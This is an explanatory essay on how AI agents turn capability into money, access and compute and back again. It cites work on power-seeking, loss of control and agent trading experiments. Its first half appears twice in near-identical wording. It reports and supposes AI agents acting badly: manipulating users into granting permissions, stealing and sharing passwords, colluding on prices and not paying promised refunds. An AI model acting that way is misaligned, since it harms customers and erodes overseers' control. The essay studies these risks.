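# How AI systems turn capability into position, and position into capability

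## What capability and position are, and how one becomes the other

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task over many steps. It selects an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result and selects the next action. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights during training, using text and other data, and the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. A developer or customer then adds instructions, stored documents, a web browser, passwords and sometimes a payment account.

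Two agents can therefore differ because one has a better model or because one has more to work with. Writers on AI risk study both differences and how one turns into the other. A capable agent may earn or steal more to work with, and having more lets an agent complete harder tasks. If each step makes the next easier, the process could reinforce itself.

### Definitions

Capability is what a system can do with a given set of resources, measured by the tasks it completes. To compare the capability of two models, an evaluator gives both the same computing time, documents and tools and sees which completes more tasks. Effective capability is what one set of weights achieves with a particular amount of computing power, data and tools, so it can change while the weights stay the same. Position is what a system holds or can reach in the world, such as money, accounts, permissions, computing power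 and people who act on its behalf.

Computing power falls under two of these definitions. A rented server is part of an agent's position as long as the agent can use it, and it raises the agent's effective capability when the agent puts it to work. This overlap causes no confusion over a single task, but it might over years in which position and capability have been producing each other.

A strong model in a sealed test environment with no network connection may be able to find flaws in banking software that every human auditor has missed, but it can't move money because it isn't connected to any account. A weaker model with administrator rights at a bank couldn't find such a flaw, but it doesn't need one to reset passwords, raise transfer limits or lock customers out with a few commands. Even a clumsy mistake by this model would do real damage. The strong model has more capability, while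 the weaker one has a better position. If the bank replaced the weaker model with the strong one, the strong model's position and effective capability would both increase sharply, even though its weights would be unchanged.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar comparison between two identical models, one in isolation and one that talks to users, calls tools and contributes to decisions. It adds that even a system that can only produce text has some indirect influence if people rely on its recommendations, so isolation is rarely complete as long as somebody reads the output.

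Position includes both affordances and permissions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines affordances as the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and permissions as the authorisations to use them. At the bank, the connection to the customer database is an affordance and the right to change entries is a permission. A model with read-only rights has the connection but cannot alter a balance.

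Philosophers make a related distinction between generic and specific abilities. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates it with a baseball player. "He can hit a home run" is a generic claim, while "he can hit one on the next pitch" is a specific claim. Most published statements about AI models, such as "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam", are generic. Whether a model can empty a particular account tomorrow morning is a specific question, and the answer depends largely on the model's position.

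### The routes in each direction

Conversion is the use of capability to gain position, or of position to gain capability. A system can gain position through trade, persuasion or hacking, which differ in the consent of the other party. In trade, the other party agrees and receives something in return, as when a customer pays an agent for writing a program. Persuasion also relies on agreement, but the system gets it by changing what the other party believes or wants, and that person may receive nothing. Hacking takes access without the consent of whoever controls it. In practice these routes mix, as when a system hacks an account using a password that it tricked an employee into revealing by email. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions, although how much authority superior intelligence can win from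 people is disputed.

Position becomes capability through computing power, data and tools. More computing power lets an agent work longer on a problem, or try many solutions at once and keep the one that passes a test. Data can be as simple as a manual that the model reads before it starts. Tools perform operations that the model does badly or cannot do at all, such as exact arithmetic on long numbers.

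### What access changes in a model

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) defines three terms that describe the effect of access more exactly. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do under any imaginable set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its current situation. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat but not the contextual capability, because nobody has loaded it onto a machine. A model that fails at adding two six-digit numbers but has a web browser can open a calculator page, so the addition is one of its reachable capabilities.

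In this scheme, more access increases the contextual and reachable capabilities without changing the absolute ones. Training can do nearly the reverse. A model that learns from a fixed body of text, with no connection to anything, may gain a great deal of absolute capability while all it can actually do is output predictions for the current batch of data.

Effective capability is close to contextual capability, with one difference. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and searchable document stores as parts of the system, so in their view a manual for attack software in the prompt could change what the system itself can do. Holding the weights fixed avoids having to decide what counts as part of the system.

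Reachable capability already includes conversion, since it covers whatever the system could do after acquiring more resources. That makes it hard to measure, because the definition sets neither a probability nor a deadline for what a system "could" obtain, and resources range from a free calculator page to a company's password-protected computing cluster, which is much harder to get. To measure a model's reachable capabilities, an evaluator has to find out how often and how quickly the model obtains such resources.

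Gaining access changes an agent's weights only if it leads to further training, which uses computing power and example data to produce a new set of weights. As Sienicki and Sienicki explain, a language model can respond differently to new instructions, examples and observations while its weights remain unchanged, and what it reads during a conversation does not become lasting knowledge in the weights. The surrounding software may save notes in an external memory, but those notes are files that someone can delete.

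This affects how long a gain lasts. When a bank revokes an agent's administrator rights, the agent loses everything those rights let it do. But if someone has already trained a model on the bank's records, revoking the rights does not remove what the model learned from those records.

### Why resources help in principle

There is a simple formal reason to expect resources to be useful. Sienicki and Sienicki state it in terms of policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and each policy has a value, the result one can expect from following it. Let Π₁ be the set of policies open to an agent now, and let Π₂ contain all of those and perhaps some more. Then:

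best attainable value in Π₂ ≥ best attainable value in Π₁

Whatever was best before is still available, so the best option in the larger set cannot be worse. (The exact statement uses the supremum, the least upper bound of the values, because an infinite set of policies may have no single best member.)

A new tool doesn't always improve an agent's best result, and getting the tool can make that result worse. Suppose an agent has two methods for a job, which succeed 50% and 60% of the time. A tool that adds a third method with a 45% success rate leaves the agent's best result at 60%, while one with an 80% success rate raises it to 80%. Now suppose getting the 45% tool takes half the agent's time, which cuts the old methods' success rates to 30% and 40%. The agent's best result falls from 60% to 45%, even though it has more tools than before.

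The inequality does not cover that last case, because it requires the old options to keep their values and stay available without added penalty. The environment, the objective and the agent's history must also stay the same. Acquiring a resource takes time and may change the environment or provoke a response from other people. A resource may also be irrelevant. For example, more computing power does not help an agent that is waiting for a human signature. The inequality also concerns the best available policy, which a trained model may never find.

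In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proved stronger results for agents whose final goals are unknown. He models such an agent as maximising expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random without favouring any outcome. The agent's power is the range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about. If one situation makes available every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it over the other.

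If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost surely picks the larger set. The proof takes the best lottery in the smaller set and shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The improved lottery is still in the larger set, so the larger set is strictly better whatever the agent's goal, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might widen an agent's options in this way, though he concedes that the example is quite idealised.

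The philosopher Gallow has objected to a similar notion of power that results of this type are close to true by definition. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is bound to be useful. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary but answers that they have consequences. For example, an agent that stands to gain in every direction will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome. I think, as Tarsney does, that the greater difficulty is that real choices almost always involve trade-offs, where each option leaves open some possibilities that the other closes.

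## What capability and position are, and how one becomes the other

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task over many steps. It selects an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result and selects the next action. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights during training, using text and other data, and the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. A developer or customer then gives the model instructions and access to stored documents, a web browser, passwords and sometimes a payment account.

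Two agents can therefore differ because one has a better model or because one has more to work with. Writers on AI risk study both differences and how one can lead to the other. A capable agent may earn or steal more to work with, and an agent with more to work with can complete harder tasks. If each step makes the next one easier, the process could reinforce itself.

### Definitions

Capability is what a system can do with a given set of resources, measured by the tasks it completes. To compare the capability of two models, an evaluator gives both the same computing time, documents and tools and sees which completes more tasks. Effective capability is what one set of weights achieves when given a particular amount of computing power, data and tools, so it can change while the weights stay the same. Position is what a system holds or can reach in the world, such as money, accounts, permissions,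 computing power and people who act on its behalf.

Computing power appears in two of these definitions. A rented server is part of an agent's position as long as the agent can use it, and it raises the agent's effective capability when the agent does use it. This overlap causes no confusion over a single task, but it might over years in which capability and position have been producing each other.

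A strong model in a sealed test environment with no network connection has more capability but less position than a weaker model with administrator rights at a bank. The strong model may be able to find flaws in banking software that every human auditor has missed, but it cannot move money because it has no connection to an account. The weaker model could not find such a flaw, but it does not need one to reset passwords, raise transfer limits or lock customers out with a few commands, and even a clumsy mistake would do real damage. If the bank replaced the weaker model with the strong one, the strong model's weights would not change, but its position and effective capability would both jump.

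*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar comparison between two identical models, one isolated and one that talks to users, calls tools and contributes to decisions. It also cautions that even a system that can only produce text has some indirect influence if people rely on what it recommends. A model is therefore rarely completely isolated as long as somebody reads its output.

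A system's position includes its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and its permissions, which are the authorisations to use them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draws this distinction. At the bank, the connection to the customer database is an affordance and the right to change entries is a permission. A model with read-only rights has the connection but cannot alter a balance.

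Philosophers make a related distinction between generic and specific abilities. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates it with a baseball player. Saying he can hit a home run is a generic claim, while saying he can hit one on the next pitch is a specific one. The claim that GPT-4 can pass the bar exam is generic, but whether a model can empty a particular account tomorrow morning is a specific question, and the answer depends largely on the model's position.

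### The routes in each direction

Conversion is the use of capability to gain position, or of position to gain capability. A system can gain position through trade, persuasion or hacking, which differ in the consent of the other party. In trade, the other party agrees and receives something in return, as when a customer pays an agent for writing a program. In persuasion, the other party also agrees, but only after the system has changed what they believe or want, and they may receive nothing. In hacking, the system takes access without the consent of whoever controls it. These routes can be combined, as when an email persuades an employee to reveal a password that is then used for hacking. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further affordances and permissions, although how much authority superior intelligence can win from people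 is disputed.

An AI system can turn position into capability through computing power, data and tools. With more computing power, an agent can work longer on a problem, or try many solutions at once and keep the one that passes a test. Data can be as simple as a manual that the model reads before it starts. A tool performs an operation that the model does badly or cannot do at all, such as exact arithmetic on long numbers.

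### What access changes in a model

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect of access more precisely by distinguishing three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat but not the contextual capability, because nobody has loaded it onto a machine. A model that can't add two six-digit numbers on its own but can browse the web has the reachable capability to add them, because it can find an online calculator.

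In this scheme, giving a system more access increases its contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute ones. Training can do nearly the reverse. A model that learns from a fixed body of text, with no connection to anything else, may gain a great deal of absolute capability while all it can do is output predictions for the current batch of data.

Effective capability is close to contextual capability, but Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and searchable document stores as parts of the system. Under their definition, a manual for attack software in the prompt could change what the system itself is capable of. Holding the weights fixed avoids having to decide what counts as part of the system.

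Reachable capability already includes conversion, since it covers whatever the system could do after acquiring more resources. That makes it hard to measure. A free calculator page is easier to get access to than a company's password-protected computing cluster, but the definition sets neither a probability nor a deadline for what a system could obtain. To measure a model's reachable capabilities, an evaluator has to find out how often and how quickly the model can obtain resources.

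Gaining access changes an agent's weights only if it leads to further training, which uses computing power and data to produce a new set of weights. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a language model can respond differently to new instructions, examples and observations while its weights stay the same, and what it reads during a conversation does not become lasting knowledge in the weights. The surrounding software may save notes in an external memory, but those notes are files that someone can delete.

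A gain in capability can last after a position is lost. If a bank revokes an agent's administrator rights, the agent can no longer do what those rights allowed. But if somebody has trained a model on the bank's records in the meantime, revoking the rights does not remove what the model learned.

### Why resources help in principle

There is a simple formal reason to expect resources to be useful. Sienicki and Sienicki state it in terms of policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and each policy has a value, the result one can expect from following it. Let Π₁ be the set of policies open to an agent now, and let Π₂ contain all of those and perhaps some more. Then:

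best attainable value in Π₂ ≥ best attainable value in Π₁

Whatever was best before is still available, so the best option in the larger set cannot be worse. (The exact statement uses the supremum, the least upper bound of the values, because an infinite set of policies may have no single best member.)

This is a weak claim, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent has two methods for a job, which succeed 50% and 60% of the time. If a new tool adds a third method that succeeds 45% of the time, the agent's best success rate stays at 60%. If the third method succeeds 80% of the time, the best rate rises to 80%. But suppose getting the 45% tool takes half the agent's time, which cuts the success rates of the old methods to 30% and 40%. The agent's best success rate then falls from 60% to 45%, even though it has gained a tool.

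The inequality does not cover that last case, because it requires the old options to keep their values and stay available without any added penalty. The environment, the objective and the agent's history must also stay the same. In practice, acquiring a resource takes time, and it may change the environment or provoke a response from other people. The resource may also be irrelevant, as more computing power is to an agent that is waiting for a human signature. The inequality also concerns the best available policy, which a trained model may never find.

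Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proved stronger results for agents whose final goals nobody knows. He models such an agent as maximising expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. In his model, the agent's power is the range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the situation that offers more.

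If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost surely picks the larger set. The proof takes the best lottery in the smaller set and shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The improved lottery is still in the larger set, so the larger set is strictly better for any goal, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney suggests that resources such as money, energy and computing power might widen an agent's options in this way, though he concedes that the example is quite idealised.

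The philosopher Gallow has objected, about a similar notion of power, that results of this type are nearly true by definition. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then of course power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary but answers that they have consequences, because an agent that stands to gain in every respect will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for that gain. He also raises a greater difficulty, that most real choices involve trade-offs in which each option opens some possibilities that the other closes.

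A better measure of power can't fix this, because Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations would predict which ones an agent with unknown goals prefers. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes in either of two situations. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, which leaves about 8% for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should prefer the first situation, where it is certain to avoid it, to the second, where its chance of avoiding it is about 92%. An agent that only wants one particular outcome should prefer the second, where its chance of getting it is 25% instead of about 11%.

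Tarsney thinks his results predict most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and relatively little about agents in a world of many strong parties. Today's agents are in the second situation, working among companies, governments and other agents. The mathematics gives a reason to expect that resources will often be useful to them, but it doesn't give the rate at which they turn resources into results, which can only be found by observation.

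### Who holds the gain

When an agent earns money, the money usually belongs to someone else. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe that modern AI systems act with a high degree of independence but lack legal personhood. They focus on responsibility, and propose a way to trace afterwards what people, organisations and AI systems each contributed to an outcome. Without legal personhood, a system also ordinarily cannot own a bank balance, so the payment for its work goes to the user who set the task or the company that runs the system.

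Suppose an agent writes software for a client, and the client pays the agent's user $500. The agent's capability has produced a gain in position, but the user holds it, and the agent benefits only if the user gives it a budget. An agent with a company credit card can spend money it does not own, which counts as position under the definition above until the company cancels the card. An agent can also use stolen access, even though it has no legal right to it. If it shares a stolen password with other copies of itself, the others will still have it after one copy is deleted.

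The holder may also be the developer. A company that sells access to a model can spend the revenue on computing power and train a successor. This benefits the later model but leaves the original model's weights unchanged. Whether this counts as the AI system growing stronger depends on whether "the system" means one set of weights, a line of models, or the company together with its models.

### Why timing matters

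The forecaster Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that people should plan around the point of no return, when those working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That point may come years before the day AI systems seize political control.

Kokotajlo gives three hypothetical examples. In the first, a superhuman agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals and rival developers are about to build their own. In the second, weak, narrow systems have spread through the economy and earn so much that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously. The confined agent has great capability and hardly any position. In the other two cases, the systems are mostly weak and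 the obstacle is the position they have given companies and political factions, so measuring capability alone would give no warning of either.

These cases are hypothetical, and when a point of no return arrives always depends on what a given person or institution can do. A government that can shut down data centres reaches it later than a researcher who can only publish. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may fade over several years rather than end on a single day. Similarly, Stix and colleagues call loss of control a creeping problem and say it may be hard to tell when control was lost. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get by themselves, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if a malfunction or a wrong goal triggers it. This state can exist before any harm has occurred.

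Defenders have to compare the speed of conversion with the speed of their own response. If an agent can turn a stolen password into lasting access within an hour, and the owner reads the logs once a week, the best chance to intervene may pass days before any damage appears.

Four questions therefore apply to any case of conversion:

- How fast is it? Conversion speed is the time from the first attempt to a usable gain.
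- How reliable is it? Conversion reliability is the share of attempts that produce a gain which lasts long enough to be of use. Passwords expire and owners revoke access, so the loss rate, the share of a gain that disappears per unit of time, matters as well.
- Who holds the gain: a single agent, a group of copies, the developer or a user?
- Does it feed back? A feedback loop is a chain of conversions that returns to its starting point, for example from capability to money, from money to computing power, and from computing power to more capability.

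## Trade between AI agents in a real marketplace

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published the following April, is probably the most direct measurement so far of how much a more capable agent gains by trading. The sums were small, but in part of the experiment Anthropic assigned stronger and weaker models at random, so who got a better agent did not depend on what they had to sell.

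### A week of trading

Each employee had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the person had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they would pay and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the workplace chat program Slack, and nobody could step in or approve a deal once trading had begun.

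Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People handed over the goods afterwards for only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants answered a survey before learning which market was real and how the four differed.

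Because many items sold in more than one market, Anthropic could compare prices for the same object. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. These values imply 95% intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. The direction of each effect is therefore fairly certain, but its true size could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The average item cost about $20, so each advantage was about an eighth of the price.

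Agents were randomly assigned but deals were not, so Anthropic cautions that the estimates may overstate the effect on price if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades. In one comparison that avoids this problem, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users (p = 0.001). An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

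The instructions people gave their agents made less difference than which model the agents ran on. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, no significant effect remained. Aggressive buyers paid no less than polite ones.

Participants hardly noticed which model they had. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily occur by chance (p = 0.345). On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. A survey of 28 people could miss a moderate preference. Still, if people cannot tell that they are getting worse prices, they have little reason to switch to a better agent, and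 the other side's advantage will last longer.

The 69 participants made 186 deals, so on average each sold about 2.7 items and bought as many. Based on the estimated price differences, having Opus instead of Haiku was worth about $14 per person over the week, plus any gains from extra deals. All of that went to the employees, though one participant told her agent to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. It bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3, which Anthropic keeps in its office on Claude's behalf.

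### Creating value and capturing it

Suppose the owner of a bike would sell it for anything above $30 and a buyer would pay up to $80. A sale at any price in between makes the two of them $50 better off in total. At $38 the seller gains $8 and the buyer $42, while at $65 the seller gains $35 and the buyer $15. In general, if the buyer values the item at v, the seller values it at c and the price is p:

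(v − p) + (p − c) = v − c

When an agent gets a better price, the other side loses the same amount, so the agent captures more of the gain from the trade without adding to it. To create value, an agent has to bring about a trade that would not otherwise have happened, or find terms that suit both sides better.

The price differences in Project Deal were therefore capture. The extra deals are harder to classify, because an Opus agent may have found a buyer nobody else would have found, or may just have reached a willing buyer before a Haiku agent did. The four markets closed 782 deals in total. The real one, where every agent was Opus, closed 186, and the three simulated ones averaged about 199. These totals give no evidence that a market full of strong agents closes more deals, but the comparison is rough because one of the simulated markets was also all-Opus.

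*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied capture on its own by having a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate the price of a car, an electronic device or a property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The study tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models against one another and against DeepSeek-R1, a strong model. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 won bigger discounts as buyers and conceded smaller ones as sellers.

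In these negotiations, the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by 14.9 percentage points when the buyer was the old model GPT-3.5, but changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Project Deal found almost equal effects for the two roles. Only the sellers here knew the wholesale cost, which may explain some of the difference, since a stronger model can do more with information that the other side lacks.

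OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1, which balanced price against the risk of losing the sale, earned the highest total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. Some buyer agents exceeded their budgets, and some seller agents accepted prices below cost.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured value creation and value capture separately. In its supply-chain game, a buyer and a seller negotiate, but only the buyer knows how strong demand is. They must agree on both a quantity and a payment, so a bad contract can shrink the total gain. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 of these negotiations. Excluding the cost of delay, the strongest models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint gain and the weakest group achieved 91.0%. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for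 one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest models never accepted such contracts.

Capability explained much less about who got the gain. The largest influence was patience, the share of a deal's value that would remain, according to the prompt, if agreement took another round. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment was designed to produce. The split also depended on which company made the model. When two copies of one model negotiated, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model got only 27% when it sold to the strongest models of the other two companies.

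Within one family, the stronger model still tended to do better. When Liang and Xu replaced GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as buyer and left the seller unchanged, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. This agrees with Project Deal and the Qwen experiment, which also compared models from a single company. Across companies, the evidence conflicts. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models generally won there too, but their models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3. Liang and Xu instead matched the companies' best models against each other. Capability may decide the split only when one model has a large lead.

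Creating value and capturing value are different conversions because they depend on different things. An agent captures more when the other side is weaker, less patient or less informed, so its advantage shrinks when the other side buys a better agent or changes a line in a prompt. An agent that creates value also leaves the other side better off, which gives that side a reason to come back, but the agent's owner may keep only a small part of that value.

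### Running a business for months

A bad trade in Project Deal cost someone a few dollars and had no effect on the next trade, but a bad purchase can leave a business with stock it still has to sell. Anthropic explored this in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. In a related trial at a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reported that the business started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

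Simulations allow researchers to repeat such trials cheaply. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to run. In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the business failed because the agent did not get its products into the machine. The agent searched for a support team that did not exist, emailed imaginary executives about the company's collapse and then sent out a notice that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the agent sent more emails protesting that the charges were unauthorised.

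Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version that lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Early in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. That summer, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on a simulated San Francisco street. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has estimated that a good strategy in Vending-Bench 2 could earn roughly $63,000 in a year, so the models still have a lot of room to improve.

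Some of this income would be hard to keep outside a simulation. TechRadar reported that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and never paid it, and that in the competitive version it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. In the summer test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Real customers complain about unpaid refunds, and price-fixing is generally illegal.

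The most demanding of these tests, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026), put one agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan in starting cash. New stock takes three days to arrive at a shared warehouse, every visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, and products expire. The simulation bases demand on six months of sales records from real machines, but the profit margins and customers' response to prices are assumptions. The paper compares the agent with a simple program that uses standard inventory formulas and no language model.

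| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Growth per US dollar of model fees (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | no model fees |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 1,920 |

All 15 runs, three per model, ended with more than the starting cash, a great improvement on the emails of 2025. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the inventory formulas, which it did in all three of its runs. The other four models turned capability into money less effectively than the formulas, which cost almost nothing to run.

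Growth also slowed between around the first month and around the fifth. Average daily growth fell for every model, and in 13 of the 15 runs. Weather, holidays and stock levels changed over the same period, so Shi and colleagues don't claim that the agents' mistakes caused the slowdown. But their records show how mistakes build up. One Kimi K3 agent bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, including products that hadn't sold at all in that time. It ordered 80 more units of one product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. Each surplus unit ties up cash, adds to the rent and may expire.

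Some agents fixed a mistake and then made it again. On day 163, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left in total. It corrected the plan, but on day 168 it submitted the same four impossible orders and corrected them the same way. The agents had a notebook for recording lessons. Since the models' weights stayed fixed, a correction could last only if the agent kept it in its notebook or conversation history and then acted on it.

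### From profit to computing power

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn of a loop in which "economic advantage buys superior agentic capability, which in turn extracts further economic rents". The winners in their account are people and companies who can afford better agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, restate the hypothesis with the agents themselves as the earners. Capable agents would make money by doing business, spend it on computing power and become more capable.

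Both groups cite Zhu and colleagues as evidence. Those experiments support only the step from capability to better deals, since no agent in them spent its profits. Reid and colleagues say that there is a theoretical basis for the idea that agents capture the infrastructure around them, but that nobody has yet observed this at scale.

The profit belongs to the agent's owner, so unless the agent can pay for its own servers, the loop depends on the owner spending the profit to make the agent more capable. But the owner has many other ways to use the money. For example, a vending company that has done well with 20 machines might buy 20 more, which increases its position but leaves the agent as capable as before.

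The amount of AI work that money buys also depends on the model. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists the cost of running current models through a 30-task benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest setting costs about $1,575 per run and scores 40.0%, while GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $100 and scores 29.3%. The $14 that an Opus agent was worth in Project Deal would pay for about four attempts at a task by GPT-6.1 Sol, or about a quarter of one attempt by Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 costs about 16 times as much but might not perform better, because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely.

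A successful business could afford far more than that. The AutoVend figures imply that GPT-6.1 Sol used about $240 of computing per run and increased the company's assets by about 269,000 yuan, so model fees were a trivial expense. But every model in that test already ran at its highest reasoning setting, so the owner could not have bought a better result just by raising that setting.

The same data give a rough idea of how returns diminish. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and produced 2.9 times the growth in assets. If one smooth curve connected the two, the elasticity of growth with respect to spending (the percentage change in growth for each 1% of extra spending) would be:

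ln 2.9 / ln 80 ≈ 0.24

Doubling the spending would then raise growth by about 18%. The extra $240 would still be an excellent investment, but each further round of reinvestment would add proportionally less. Buying capability can therefore be very profitable without starting a loop that speeds up. The comparison is between two different models in one simulated market, so it can't show what more computing power would do for a single model.

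Training a leading model costs far more than running one for longer. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a few large technology companies can afford to train one. The loop between capability and position is more realistic for those companies, because a growing firm can already afford more chips and data (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

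The remaining obstacle is competition, because when anyone can rent the same model, an owner's advantage lasts only until others rent it too. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, although the averages cover different goods. The model's supplier may also take part of the profit by charging more for the model.

Sharp and colleagues think competition could favor either small or large firms. Falling prices and models that are good enough for most purposes would let small firms do work that used to need a large staff, but large firms can run more agents at once and have data that nobody else can buy. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how such a lead could grow, since agents generate training data as they work and the firm can use it to improve them. Renting a model does not protect this lead by itself,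 so the lasting advantage would come from the data, which is part of the firm's position.

Giving everyone equal money to start with would not remove the advantage of a better agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user the same amount of a special currency for agents, but concede that more capable agents may bid more effectively. Project Deal gave everyone $100, and the Opus users still got better prices.

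The best argument for taking the hypothesis seriously is the volume of trade. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do, and an advantage worth an eighth of the price adds up to a lot of money over thousands of trades. The advantage would last that long only if the losing side kept using its weaker agents. People in Project Deal barely noticed that they were losing, so this could happen in consumer markets. It is less likely among companies that compare suppliers' prices every week.

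### Reputation

Reputation might produce a similar loop. Reid and colleagues call it reputation capture when agents with a good reputation attract more business, receive more ratings and so strengthen their reputation, whatever the quality of their work. Tomašev and colleagues see a benefit too, because agents that do reliably good work could charge more and customers would know whom to trust. They propose digital certificates that an agent can show to prove its record. But a customer who always picks the best-rated agent never finds out whether a newcomer is better.

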